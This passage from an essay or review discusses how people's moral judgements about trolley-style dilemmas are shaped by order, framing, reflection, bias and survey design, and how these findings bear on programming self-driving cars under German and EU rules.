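The order effect may even come from an effort to be consistent. Someone who has just condemned pushing a man to his death has a reason to judge flipping the switch more harshly. Her two answers then agree better, but which one she adjusts depends on the order of the questions.

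Contrary to what dual-process theory predicts, the instructions to reflect led people who followed them to judge pushing and dropping to be worse, and only 39% of them gave both actions the same rating, compared with 54% of the rest.

### Saved or killed

The same participants also judged pairs of rescue programmes. In one story, a disease is expected to kill 800 people. Programme A will save 200 of them, while Programme B has a one in four chance of saving all 800 and a three in four chance of saving nobody. Other participants read descriptions of the same programmes that gave deaths instead, so 600 people would die under Programme A. Both programmes save 200 people on average with either wording.

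Among philosophers, 32% chose the gamble when the first story they read described people being saved, and 79% when it described people dying. The figures for the other academics were 43% and 83%. Reflection did not reduce this framing effect, and philosophers who claimed expertise in framing effects were no less susceptible. Schwitzgebel and Cushman mention an earlier study in which intelligence analysts, who assess risks for a living, showed larger framing effects than college students.

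The psychologist David Mandel has argued that such answers may be rational. If "200 people will be saved" means "at least 200", and "600 people will die" means "at least 600", the safe programme really is better under the first wording than under the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that experts presumably know the numbers are meant to be exact. They also point to the second story each person read, which used the opposite wording. If people were just reading the numbers as minimums, their second answers should have followed the new wording as strongly as first answers did. Instead, their second answers moved towards those of people who had started with the other wording. Mandel's explanation might account for part of the wording effect, but it doesn't explain this shift.

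Suppose a car can take either a path that will certainly save two of eight people in danger or one with a one in four chance of saving all eight. If the philosophers' answers carried over to traffic, 68% would want the certain path when the options were described in terms of lives saved, and 79% would want the gamble when they were described in terms of deaths. A developer could therefore end up with a cautious car or a reckless one depending on the survey's wording, and surveying more people, or more educated people, would not reveal the problem.

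### Do reflective people judge differently?

People who do well on reasoning tests tend to give more utilitarian answers. *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures* (Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues, 2020) found this link using several kinds of measure. In a doctoral thesis, Simpson (2024) found that higher scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test correlated with utilitarian tendencies, both when a dilemma required sacrificing someone else and when it required sacrificing oneself. Two preregistered studies in the thesis replicated this. Reflective people's utilitarian tendencies therefore extend to sacrificing themselves, which matters for a car that may have to endanger its own passenger.

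Simpson used process dissociation, a method that estimates utilitarian and deontological tendencies separately. It adds dilemmas in which the harmful act would do more harm than good, so that duty and consequences both count against it. The model assumes that people judge by consequences with probability *U*. Otherwise they follow the rule against harm with probability *D*, and accept the harm if they follow neither. This gives

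P(reject harm, duty and consequences conflict) = (1 − *U*) × *D*,

P(reject harm, duty and consequences agree) = *U* + (1 − *U*) × *D*.

If someone rejects the harm in 50% of the conflicting dilemmas and 90% of the others, *U* is the difference, 0.4, and *D* is 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.83. But a lazy respondent who always chooses to do nothing rejects the harm every time, so her *U* is 0 and her *D* is 1, and she looks like a perfect follower of duty. Some researchers therefore add dilemmas in which doing nothing breaks a moral norm.

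Reflective people may also differ from others in education or in their intuitions, so their different answers don't show that reflection changes answers. Rehren combined experiments that tried to increase or reduce how much people thought, and found an average effect of only 0.06 standard deviations. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one from the group meant to think more would give the more utilitarian answer about 52% of the time. Even this may be too high, because small studies with unwelcome results seem to have gone unpublished. One correction for the missing studies brought the estimate to −0.02, and another, which is known to overcorrect, brought it to −0.11. Neither the studies that used cognitive load nor those that prompted people to reflect had an average effect significantly different from zero.

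*Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports on research in which thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to moral norms, but not more sensitive to consequences. Their general preference for acting or not acting stayed the same. If that preference came from laziness, thinking about reasons should have weakened it.

If a developer kept only the answers of people with high reflection scores, the data would become more utilitarian, but it would be better only if utilitarian answers were better, which the test can't establish. In *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy*, De Neys (2020) warns against inferring that utilitarian judgements are correct because they come from slow thinking and slow thinking is correct. He rejects both premises. The two-response experiments count against the idea that utilitarian judgements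 need slow thinking, and even in arithmetic slow thinking is not always more accurate. Asked whether (32 − 8) / 4 leaves a remainder, some people work through the steps, while others notice that all the numbers are even and guess that it doesn't. On problems where the shortcut gives the right answer, people with less mental capacity did better than those with more, who tended to calculate and sometimes made mistakes.

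### What effort can check

Effort helps when people have something to check their answer against. Anyone who adds up the prices of the bat and the ball can see that 10 cents is wrong. De Neys cites a large set of experiments on classic reasoning problems in which restricting people's ability to think lowered accuracy from 62% to 52%.

Judgements about traffic contain many such checkable parts. In one of the classic problems, people can win a prize by drawing a red marble from either a tray with 1 red marble in 10 or a tray with 9 in 100. Many choose the larger tray because it has more red marbles, although it gives them a 9% chance of winning instead of 10%. Someone comparing two ways of overtaking could make the same mistake. If passing close injures 9 cyclists in every 100,000 passes, and moving over causes 1 equally serious crash in every 10,000, passing close looks worse but is slightly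 safer. A respondent who makes the effort to compare the rates will correct the mistake. She will also be more likely to notice that a red light in the picture is meant for the pedestrian, or that she pressed the wrong button.

People have fewer ways to check the moral part of the judgement, but they can look for inconsistency. A person who sees both descriptions of the disease programmes, and works out that the programmes are the same, knows that she must give up at least one of two conflicting answers. But she needs to see both descriptions. Participants told to reflect were asked to imagine other descriptions for themselves, and this did not help. A person who notices the conflict still has to decide which answer to keep.

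Effort can also entrench a mistake. *The Dual Process model* describes rationalisation, in which people deliberate only to justify the intuition that already dominates. Philosophers may be good at this. In a 2012 experiment, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked whether it is worse to use someone's death as a means of saving others than to cause it as a side effect, a principle called the doctrine of double effect. Among philosophers, 62% endorsed the principle after reading the earlier cases in one order, and 46% after reading them in the other. They seem to have adjusted the principle to fit judgements that the order had already shifted.

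This evidence is mixed. In 2015 the order made no significant difference to philosophers' support for the doctrine (59% and 62%). However, the choice of cases affected their views on another principle. Thirty-two percent of the philosophers who had read about the trapdoor said harming someone face to face is morally better than harming him less personally, compared with 22% of those who had read about the push. The other academics showed no clear shift.

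People with a stake in the answer have more reason to rationalise. Careful thought might show a passenger that pedestrians matter as much as she does, or it might help her find reasons to treat her own case differently. *When Fast Thinking Meets Bad Emotion* describes conflicting results on whether intuitive thinking makes people more or less hypocritical, and some of the research suggests that intuitive thinkers are more likely to hold themselves to the standards they apply to others. Expertise doesn't reliably protect against the influence of perspective either. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite work in which whether participants imagined themselves or someone else in the situation affected philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's, but in the opposite direction.

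Effort therefore removes much of the random error in training answers, along with distortions from misreading a scene or a number. It doesn't reliably remove the effects of question order and wording, and there is little sign that it weakens a general preference for inaction. There is also little reason to expect it to remove contested preferences, such as a preference for saving the young.

Participants in these experiments reflected alone and only briefly, for a minute and a half. Thinking for longer, or arguing with someone who disagrees, might help more. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest looking beyond individual effort, to changing how a choice is presented or training people with feedback and social support. Feedback would help with the marbles, because people can draw from both trays many times and count the red ones. Feedback is harder to provide for a traffic dilemma, because respondents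 can learn how many people were hurt but not whether the car was right to swerve.

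## Which influences on a judgement count as bias?

If there is no way to check whether the car was right to swerve, researchers can't find bias by marking answers wrong. They have to look at what influenced the answers and decide which influences don't belong. Some influences do belong. For example, someone who chooses to hit one person rather than five is influenced by the number of people, and hardly anyone would call that a bias.

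Complaints about bias in this field rest on four different tests, and an influence can fail one of them while passing another.

### Four tests

One test is whether the respondent would disown the influence on reflection. A driver who swerved because a horn startled her won't defend the horn as a reason for swerving. This test is the easiest to justify, because it corrects people only by their own standards. But it relies on what people say about themselves, and someone may disown a preference for saving executives only because it sounds bad. It also doesn't count a prejudice as bias if the person who holds it is content with it.

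Another test is whether the influence comes from a limit that the car does not share, such as slow reflexes or fear. This test needs care, because people's limits also shape their sensible habits. Driving instructors teach learners to brake rather than swerve when an animal runs out, partly because swerving may make them lose control. A survey respondent who follows this advice is judging what a driver who might skid should do, and a computer that can calculate the tyres' grip may not need the advice.

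The test of origin is whether a judgement arose in a way that makes it unreliable. A judgement is unreliable if its cause would have produced it whether or not it was right. It may still be right, but only by chance, like a stopped clock that happens to show the correct time.

Under the test of equal standing, an influence counts as bias if it conflicts with the law or with the equal claims of the people at risk. The test applies to what a judgement favours, however it arose, so even a calm, informed and sincere judgement can fail. The human-rights objection to programming cars from the Moral Machine's results rests on this test. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires the law to protect everyone's right to life, and Article 14 forbids discrimination in securing that right on grounds such as sex, race, property or social origin. On this view, a law that let cars always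 hit the old person in one country and the child in another would deny those people equal protection. Without such a program, each of them might have had an even chance of surviving, and the program would cut one person's chance to zero.

The point about even chances is weak, since a car that stays in its lane gives the person in front of it no chance either. The point about discrimination is stronger, but clearer for some characteristics than others. Article 14 does not list age, although its list ends with "other status". European courts also accept unequal treatment that has an objective and reasonable justification, so the objection still needs an argument that sparing the child has no such justification.

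### Can the origin of a judgement discredit it?

Philosophers call an attempt to discredit a judgement by explaining where it came from a debunking argument. Peter Singer and Joshua Greene aimed one at the judgement that it is wrong to push the man off the footbridge. Singer appealed to evolution. For nearly all of human history people could kill each other only at close quarters, so humans evolved a strong aversion to that kind of violence. Nobody could kill by pulling a lever until recently, so no such aversion to levers arose. Greene added brain scans, in which dilemmas like the footbridge produced more activity in areas associated with emotion. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

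1. People judge pushing to be worse than pulling the lever because pushing is up close and personal.
2. Whether a killing is up close and personal makes no moral difference.
3. So people's judgements give us no reason to think that pushing is worse.

Selim Berker, a philosopher at Harvard, replied in 2009 that the argument's moral force comes from its second premise, which no brain scan supports. We decide that closeness is irrelevant by thinking about it, which means relying on another moral intuition. He also argued that the appeal to evolution would discredit the judgement that five deaths are worse than one, since that judgement presumably has an evolutionary history as well.

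In a response quoted in *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance* (Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues, 2018), Greene agrees with Berker that scientific findings yield no moral conclusion without a moral premise, but maintains that they can do "important work" in a moral argument.

Greene seems right about this, at least where the moral premise is uncontroversial. Nearly everyone accepts that the role a respondent is told to imagine is morally irrelevant, but only an experiment like Frank's could show that it shifts people's answers, because no respondent would give it as her reason.

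Preferences based on age are harder to debunk in this way. Suppose psychologists showed that adults spare children because evolution favoured parents who protected their young. This would debunk the preference only if a judgement with that history had nothing to do with what is right, and people who would spare the child will deny that. Evolved responses can be correct. Evolution also gave people a fear of heights, for example, and heights are dangerous. A debunking argument therefore works against influences that people already agree are irrelevant, but against other influences it works only for people who share the debunker's moral views.

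### Five influences, four tests

The table applies the tests to five influences from the experiments. Several entries are judgement calls.

| Influence | Would people disown it? | Does it come from a limit the car lacks? | Is its origin unreliable? | Does it conflict with law or equal standing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panicked swerve | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Preference for staying in lane | Some would | Partly | Disputed | No |
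| Self-protection | Some would | Partly | Probably | Only at the expense of uninvolved people |
| Social status | Most would | No | Probably | Yes |
| Age | Opinion is divided | No | Disputed | Yes, in Germany |

All four tests count the panicked swerve as a bias. The last entry in its row may look odd, since panic is often a legal excuse. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which the transport minister appointed to draw up guidelines, notes that a driver who kills one person in an emergency to save others acts unlawfully but not necessarily culpably. That can excuse the driver, but it gives a programmer no reason to write the same swerve into software. Programming a car to swerve without regard to who is in the way would mean treating nobody's life as worth protecting.

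The preference for staying in lane comes partly from reluctance to act, which a car lacks, and partly from moral conviction. Bergmann and colleagues remark that people who want the car just to brake and hold its course often believe they have avoided the moral question, even though that choice is an answer to it.

A driver's urge to protect herself comes partly from terror, which a car doesn't feel, and partly from an interest in staying alive, which a passenger still has when a computer drives. That interest makes the passenger a poor judge of how much her life should count against other people's, but it doesn't show that she is wrong to want to live.

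Social status fails three tests. Moral Machine visitors mostly gave up the preference for sparing higher-status people when they answered with a slider. The preference was also stronger in more unequal countries, which suggests but does not prove that people absorb it from their surroundings.

The tests for bias give different results for age. In Bigman and Gray's reworded survey, most people chose equal treatment, but nearly four in ten still wanted to save the children. This preference grew when people had more time, so it doesn't come from haste. It may be an instinct, or people may reason that a child has more life to lose. German rules forbid self-driving cars from acting on it in either case.

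Age also differs from status and gender in a way that matters for equal standing. Everyone who reaches old age was once a child, so a rule that favours children could treat people alike over their whole lives, which a rule that favours executives could not do. But someone who is already 70 when the rule takes effect is disadvantaged by it without having had its protection. Calling the preference for the young a "bias" takes a side in this dispute without giving a reason.

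### What 189 drivers did, and what the commission said

Bergmann and colleagues' experiment allows the closest comparison between intuitions and official rules, because they collected their data in Germany at about the time the ethics commission reported. They recruited 216 people and analysed the 189 who finished and had mastered the controls. The average age was 24, and two thirds were men. Most took part at Osnabrück University and the rest at the city hall or a vehicle inspection centre. Participants drove in virtual reality and had four seconds to choose a lane, as in the slow trials of the 2017 Osnabrück experiment.

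In three trials, one man stood in one lane and two, four or six men in the other. Participants hit the single man in 95.4% of these trials, whichever lane they had started in.

Bergmann and colleagues count this as agreement with the commission, but the commission's text is more guarded. In its ninth rule, it says that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable", but also that nobody may offset victims against one another. The commission reconciles the two by distinguishing decisions made before a crash from those made during one. Before a crash, nobody knows who the victims will be, so a program that lowers everyone's risk equally is in everyone's interest, including that of the person it later kills. Compulsory vaccination similarly benefits everyone in advance although it harms a few. In the emergency itself, the commission considers it wrong to sacrifice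 one person to save several. It allows that the case may be different when several lives are already under threat, but admits that it reached no consensus on this.

It is hard to see how a car could obey both halves of the rule, because a program written in advance also makes the choice in the emergency. The condition of equal benefit is also hard to meet. Suppose that in one town cars face ten crashes a year in which they must hit either one person or a group of three. If they choose at random, they kill 5 people walking alone and 15 in groups. If they always spare the group, they kill 10 people walking alone. Total deaths fall by half, but deaths among people walking alone double. The program therefore lowers everyone's risk equally only if everyone walks alone equally often.

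Participants favoured younger people, which clearly conflicts with the commission's strict ban on any distinction by personal features, including age. About 90% saved a child rather than an adult, 91% saved a child rather than an elderly man, and 72% saved an adult rather than an elderly man. Bergmann and colleagues find the inclusion of age noteworthy because Germany's constitution does not outlaw age discrimination.

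Participants could not choose equal treatment, but at most about a fifth of them can have ignored age in those four seconds. The computer assigned the lanes at random, so anyone who ignored age would have hit the child about half the time. If a fifth had ignored age and everyone else had spared the child, the child would have survived in 90% of trials. By contrast, 61% chose equal treatment in Bigman and Gray's survey. Some people who believe in equal treatment probably still spare the child when they have to hit somebody.

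A further set of trials used a kneeling man, on the theory that people would see his head as more exposed. He survived in 62% of trials against a standing man. When he replaced the standing man opposite the child, the share of people who saved the child fell from 90% to 79%. Both results suggest that people take the likely injury into account. But against the elderly man, he survived in only 67% of trials, compared with 72% for the standing man. That difference may be chance, but it is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

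In the sidewalk trials, participants drove towards a group on a one-lane street and could avoid it only by driving onto the sidewalk and hitting one person there. They chose the sidewalk in 85% of trials when the group had two people and in about 92% when it had three or more. Only 2.6% of participants never chose it. The commission says that people who take part in creating traffic risks must not sacrifice those who don't, and Bergmann and colleagues read this as a clear ban on hitting the person on the sidewalk.

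The commission's rule depends on who created the danger, which participants could not tell because the people in the road just stood there. Fifteen of the trials also varied mainly in how many people were in the way, and Bergmann and colleagues concede that this may have suggested to participants that they should count. These answers may be sincere and stable, but they do not qualify as considered judgements about sacrificing a bystander, because the participants lacked a relevant fact.

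The last comparison is between the driver's own life and the lives of others. On a mountain road, participants could spare a group only by steering towards a chasm. They did this for two people in 52% of trials, for three in 57%, for four in 63%, and for groups of five to seven in roughly 70%. About 39% of participants sacrificed themselves every time and 20% never did. Another 17% sacrificed themselves only once the group was large enough, and the remaining 24% followed no consistent pattern.

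Bergmann and colleagues take the commission's view to mean that nobody should program a car to sacrifice its passengers. The commission makes a narrower claim, that nobody may impose on a driver or passenger a duty to die for others, so self-protection is "not per se subordinate" to protecting innocent people. It also repeats that people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice the uninvolved. These two statements conflict on a mountain road where the car can avoid hitting people only by driving off a cliff. The commission discusses nearly the same case, with children playing on a hillside road, and gives no answer. It worries that a programmer who chooses the cliff is making someone else's decision.

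That worry limits what the mountain trials can justify. Participants were deciding about their own lives, and the danger was simulated. Most were willing to sacrifice themselves, but that does not show that it is permissible to sacrifice people who were not. If cars drove off the road whenever five people were in the way, about 30% of the passengers in those cars would die through a choice they would have refused to make.

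### What the law says now

Germany's act on autonomous driving, passed in July 2021, was the first comprehensive national law on cars that drive themselves within a defined area. Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022), in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, identify three principles for accidents. The car's system must aim to avoid and reduce harm. It must give human life the highest priority when different kinds of harm are unavoidable. When every option endangers someone's life, it must not weigh personal characteristics.

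The act turned the commission's ban on weighing age into law. The three principles leave open whether a car may hit one person to spare five, whether someone on the sidewalk has special protection, and whether passengers come first. Kriebitz and colleagues, one of whom sat on the commission, conclude that the act does not handle unavoidable accidents well.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, defines an unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk to occupants and other road users that is higher than with a human driver in comparable conditions. Suppose human drivers on certain roads would kill 10 passengers and 10 pedestrians a year, and automated cars would kill 2 passengers and 15 pedestrians. The total falls from 20 to 17, so by this definition alone the risk is not unreasonable,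 although pedestrians are worse off. The German ethics commission's demand for an equal reduction in everyone's risk would rule out such a car, and other requirements might too.

The European Commission's amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), shows that dilemmas can also be prevented. It makes it possible to approve self-parking cars in unlimited numbers, where registrations of each type used to be capped at 1,500 a year. In return, these cars may drive no faster than 30 kilometres an hour while parking, and they must avoid every collision with anyone who crosses their path. A car that can always stop doesn't need a rule about whom to hit, but lawmakers can't demand that ability on open roads at higher speeds.

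### Adjusting principles and judgements to each other

Where intuitions and official rules conflict, Bergmann and colleagues recommend looking for a reflective equilibrium, a state in which people have adjusted their principles and considered judgements until the two are consistent. John Rawls, the American philosopher who named it, held that we can either amend a principle that conflicts with our judgement about a case or withdraw the judgement, and that even the judgements we are surest of remain open to revision. Bergmann and colleagues think a whole society can do this, and that a rule which survives the process is morally justified.

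Their own use of the method takes a shortcut, because Rawls wanted "considered judgments duly pruned and adjusted" and a choice of lane made in four seconds is hardly a considered judgment.

A principle may change when what it requires in a particular case seems wrong. Suppose we begin with the rule that a car must never drive on a sidewalk. A child steps out from behind parked cars, the car can't stop in time, and the sidewalk is empty. On calm reflection almost everyone thinks the car should swerve, because the rule exists to keep people safe and here it would protect nobody. So we amend the rule to let a car drive on a sidewalk only if this prevents an injury and endangers nobody there. Now suppose a man is on the sidewalk forty metres further on, with a one in a million chance that the car will slide into him. The amended rule forbids the swerve, but forbidding it still seems wrong. We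 amend the rule again to let the car impose a very small risk on him, but not to drive into him. Somebody must now decide how small the risk has to be, so the rule has become a limit on acceptable risk, like the one in Geisslinger's planner.

This rule still conflicts with the choices of participants who drove into one person on the sidewalk to spare two in the road. Suppose one of these participants considers a case that Bergmann and colleagues cite from the philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin, in which two people carelessly walk into the road in front of a car. She finds it unfair that a man who kept to the sidewalk should suffer for their inattention. She also realises that if every car did what she did, nobody could rely on being safe on a sidewalk. She is surer of both points than of her choice in the simulator, so she withdraws that choice, at least for careless pedestrians.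 She might stand by it if the two had run into the road to escape a fire.

Someone else could start from the same conflict and give up the rule instead. Where people start can affect where they end up, and the order of the questions seems to have had this effect on the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Cushman studied. On age, there may well be two stable positions. One is that children should get priority because they have more to lose and everyone benefits from that priority in childhood. The other is that a person's claim to protection doesn't weaken as she gets older. Both are coherent, and people can hold either after long reflection, so choosing between them for every car on the road is a political decision.

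### Whose theory is in the filter?

A filter may simply replace public opinion with the views of whoever designs it, so that the survey makes no difference to the result. Suppose a utilitarian and someone who shares the ethics commission's views each filter Bergmann's data. The utilitarian discards the choices of everyone who drove into a group to save himself, because they had a stake in the answer. She ends up with a car that minimises deaths, which is what she wanted before she saw the data. The other person discards the preference for children, the swerves onto the sidewalk and the self-sacrifice, which overrides the majority on three questions out of four. He follows the majority on saving the greater number only because the commission thinks that counting injuries may be justifiable.

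Experts also have their own stakes. The ethics commission's 14 members included a former constitutional judge, a bishop, philosophers and engineers, as well as a member of Daimler's board and Volkswagen's head of research, whose companies sell cars to passengers.

Defenders of filtering can answer that people already reject some of their own biases. The kidney study, *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, built its filter from such rejections. The researchers asked 100 people to list four patient characteristics that should count and four that should not. They considered only characteristics that more people accepted than rejected, used the three most popular, and asked 289 other people to choose between patients who differed in those respects. Most of the first group did not regard race as acceptable, so it was kept out of the data without a philosopher having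 to exclude it.

This is a good answer for race and probably for social status, but not for age. In the same survey, 80 people said age ought to count and 10 said it ought not to. The question had offered age as an example, which must have raised the first figure, and it was about who should get a kidney, not about crashes. Still, a filter that the public designed might well remove race and keep age, whereas the German one removes both.

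The answer also assumes that people's general statements should overrule their choices in particular cases. If someone says that race is irrelevant and then favours patients of her own race, she has contradicted herself, and the researcher decides that the general statement expresses her real view. That is usually a fair guess, but it would be better to show her the contradiction and ask whether she stands by her statement or her choices.

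Leaving the data alone would not avoid the problem. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) make this point in *A Word on Machine Ethics* about Delphi, a language model trained on a large collection of people's judgements to give moral verdicts. Its developers described it as a model of what people think. Talat and colleagues object that a program that tells its users what is right is prescribing, whatever it learned from, and that an average of existing opinions can't replace the debate through which people change their norms. Their argument is stronger for a car, because a car acts on the verdict. A developer who copies the raw answers is assuming that most people's first reaction is correct, which few would defend if they had to state it.

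So every developer relies on some moral theory, but some tests require more of it than others. Removing the effects of slow reflexes requires only the premise that a car shouldn't imitate handicaps it doesn't have. Removing influences that people disown applies their own standards to them. The ban on weighing age is a substantive moral position that many respondents reject, but a parliament adopted it in public and can repeal it. The test of origin is the easiest to abuse, because a developer can use her private view of what is morally irrelevant and present the result as a psychological finding. If she removes a preference because of its origin, she ought to publish the moral premise along with the experiment.

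### Which intuitions should the car match?

Once developers filter intuitions, they can say the car "matches common intuition" only in the sense that it matches people's considered judgements. Even that claim is too strong if the filter is based on law, because a calm and informed majority might still want the car to spare the child.

The public, however, may judge a real crash by its raw reactions. Suppose a car that ignores age hits a child when it could have hit an adult. Nine in ten of Bergmann's participants would have hit the adult, and Awad and colleagues expect an outcry at the first such death. People who hear the news will probably learn the child's name but not the names of those the same software has kept alive. The German commission observes that legal judgements made in hindsight, which take account of special circumstances, are hard to turn into rules for programmers. A rule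 that seemed fair in advance can also seem deeply wrong after a crash.

Such reactions don't settle what the car should have done, but a maker or regulator who expects outrage can explain the rule before anyone dies under it. The commission says that the public is entitled to information about these systems, and that an independent body should review the guidance for programming them. Bergmann and colleagues go further and want politicians to explain and discuss their norms, and to revisit them if people's attitudes don't change significantly. Revisiting the norms is reasonable for age, where the objectors have arguments, but it would be a mistake for social status. A homeless man's claim to protection would be no weaker if the public still preferred to save executives after ten years of explanation.

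## What are good conditions for collecting moral judgements?

People gave most of the existing judgements about self-driving cars within seconds, while playing an online game, or for a few cents. Rawls described better conditions in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), which lists what makes a moral judgement a considered one, and more briefly in section 9 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971). The shorter version excludes judgements that people make hesitantly, when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from one of the answers. Such judgements are likely to be mistaken or to favour the person making them. The table combines the two lists and shows how a survey designer could apply each condition.

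| Rawls's condition | What a survey can do |
|---|---|
| The judge is calm | Set no time limit and show no screaming victims |
| She knows the facts | Brief her and check that she has understood |
| Everyone concerned has had a hearing | Include statements from cyclists, drivers and passengers |
| She feels sure of her answer | Ask how confident she is and accept "don't know" |
| She has nothing to gain or fear | Keep answers anonymous and don't assign her a role |
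| Judges at other times and places agree | Repeat the question later and with other samples |
| The conflict is real and preferably ordinary | Ask about manoeuvres that cars make every day |
| She does not deduce the answer from a principle | Ask about the case before asking about principles |

Rawls included the last condition because he wanted to use these judgements to test moral principles. If respondents get their answers by applying utilitarianism, the answers will agree with utilitarianism whatever its merits. A judgement can still be carefully considered under this condition. Someone can think about a case for a week, as long as she is thinking about the case itself and not applying a moral principle to it.

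It is hard to use people's confidence to decide which judgements to keep. Suppose 60 of 100 people want a car to give a cyclist more room and 40 want it to pass close. If 30 of the first group and 36 of the second feel sure, dropping the hesitant answers turns the majority into a minority. Some of the hesitant people may also have hesitated because they noticed oncoming traffic. It would be safer to record confidence and report the results with and without the hesitant answers.

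Respondents may also want to look good, which gives them something to gain from their answers even if the survey gives them no role. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025), a review of 29 papers, mentions two experiments in which people who cared more about social approval were more inclined to sacrifice men rather than women, although the evidence in one was marginal. Anonymity should reduce this effect, but respondents may still choose answers that let them think well of themselves.

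### Realism and calm

In nearly all the papers in that review, the argument for virtual reality is that it brings people's responses closer to what they would do in real life. It does this partly by stirring up their emotions, which is a problem if judgements made in fear don't count.

Francis, Howard and colleagues (2016), in *Virtual Morality*, found that people pushed a man off a footbridge in virtual reality far more often than people who read about the case said they would. In their second study, 30 members of the public put on a headset and stood on a virtual footbridge behind a large man. After half a minute of quiet, a voice told them a train was coming. Twenty-five seconds later, it said they could save the people on the track by pushing the man, and that it was their choice. They had ten seconds to push him with a joystick or do nothing, and 19 of them (63.3%) pushed. Another 30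 people read about the same case and had ten seconds each to answer whether pushing was morally acceptable and whether they would do it. Three (10%) said it was acceptable, and three said they would push him.

The gap isn't evidence that virtual reality improved or worsened anyone's moral judgement, because nobody in a headset had to say whether pushing was right. A person can push the man and believe she did wrong. But the difference between approving and acting doesn't fully explain the gap, since the share of readers who said they would push was just as low. People may predict their own behaviour badly, or pushing a figure on a screen may be a different act from pushing a man.

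Francis and colleagues tried to exclude the second possibility. Experience with video games did not affect who pushed, and in a follow-up with 40 people, answering written dilemmas with a joystick instead of keys made no difference. But people who never play games also know that the man isn't real. The wording also differed between the two versions, since the voice mentioned only saving people while the text added that the stranger would die. Despite random assignment, the people in headsets scored higher on a questionnaire about psychopathic traits, although the scores did not predict who pushed.

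The responses in the headset therefore seem mainly to show what people do when a voice urges them to act and a train is seconds away. They may help to predict behaviour in an emergency, but they are poor evidence of what a programmer should choose in an office. The readers' answers are not much better evidence, since the readers too had only ten seconds.

Later footbridge experiments in the review mostly find a gap in the same direction, but its size varies greatly. In one with 107 people, 43% chose the sacrifice in virtual reality and 30.8% in text. Those in virtual reality more often explained their choice by referring to the people involved, while readers more often mentioned consequences for themselves. If that result holds up, immersive scenes have one advantage, because a considered judgement should take account of the other people affected. However, people's choices did not change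 when another team made the victims more visible and audible.

It is also unclear how much calm matters. In the second study by Francis and colleagues, heart rates rose by nearly six beats a minute among people wearing the headset and by one or two among those who read the dilemma, but the rise didn't predict who pushed. Pucci and Gagliardi describe one trolley experiment in which more aroused people made fewer utilitarian choices and another in which they made more. Paramedics and fire commanders stayed calmer than other people on the virtual footbridge and felt less regret after pushing, yet pushed about as often. This suggests that mild arousal has little effect on the choice, but we can't conclude the same about terror, which is much stronger.

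Experimenters can't ethically fill that gap. Critics quoted in the review complain that the existing scenes are unrealistic. For example, participants never learn why they are on the bridge, and a disembodied voice gives them the idea of pushing. But the same critics hold that it is wrong to simulate an experience realistically if it would be wrong to put someone through it in reality. A footbridge scene realistic enough to meet their objection might traumatise participants.

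The conflict is less serious for traffic. The Osnabrück group found that people gave much the same answers to text and street scenes. A developer can therefore leave out the crash and use realistic scenes to show what text conveys badly, such as how close half a metre feels to someone on a bicycle.

### Seeing every position

Almost everyone who answers a traffic survey is sometimes a passenger and sometimes a pedestrian, so the survey's designer can't find respondents with no stake in the answer and can only try to balance their stakes.

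Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making*, criticise Bonnefon and colleagues for having respondents imagine themselves inside the car but never in front of it. This may be why respondents praised cars that minimise deaths but preferred to buy one that protected its passengers. In their own experiments, Martin and colleagues told people that they were equally likely to be the passenger or a pedestrian. They report that people then approved more strongly of the car that minimises deaths, became more willing to buy it and ride in it, and no longer approved of one car while preferring to buy another.

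The assumption that a person is equally likely to be a passenger or a pedestrian fits a law better than a purchase. If a law makes every car minimise deaths, a person bears the added risk as a passenger and gets the protection as a pedestrian. But the programming of the car she buys affects her almost entirely as a passenger, because her safety on foot depends on other people's cars. Showing her both positions may give a better judgement about what the rule should be, but it won't predict which car she will buy.

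Another method uses Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of their society without knowing who they will be in it. *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) first asked people what they would want if they had an equal chance of being anyone affected by a dilemma, then gave them the ordinary version. In the self-driving case, a law could require the car to swerve and kill one person, or to stay on its path and kill nine others. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the ten has a 1 in 10 chance of dying under the first law and a 9 in 10 chance under the second. People who had done this exercise were afterwards more likely to favour the law that saved more people.

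Martin and colleagues object that the veil-of-ignorance exercise told people to answer purely out of self-interest, and that swerving was also the safer choice. A selfish respondent and an impartial one would therefore give the same answer. This criticism is fair for the first answer but weaker for the second, which people gave after the exercise. People might have repeated their first answer to be consistent, although Huang and colleagues reported that simple anchoring did not explain their results.

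Martin and colleagues prefer even odds, which do separate selfishness from concern for numbers. Someone with a 50% chance of being the passenger and a 50% chance of being one of the nine pedestrians has a 50% chance of dying under either law, so only concern for others can give her a reason to save the nine. But even odds don't treat the ten people equally, because she is nine times as likely to be the passenger as to be any particular pedestrian.

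Neither version is morally neutral. If a respondent has an equal chance of being each person, she minimises her own risk of death by minimising the number of deaths, so the exercise builds in utilitarianism. Rawls, who used his veil to argue against utilitarianism, gave the people behind it no probabilities. The veil can also exclude considerations that many people think relevant. For example, a respondent who considers only her own odds of dying has no reason to care which pedestrian ran a red light.

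Giving people more information can also slant their judgements towards one moral theory, even if all of it is accurate. Martin and colleagues describe experiments by Kusev and others in which people more often chose to sacrifice one person to save five when they read a fuller account of each action's consequences. They also decided fastest when they had the full account and chose to save the five. Because the extra information was about consequences, it may have led people to give consequences more weight. A fuller account of what the one person had a right to expect might have pushed answers the other way.

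### Discussion in groups

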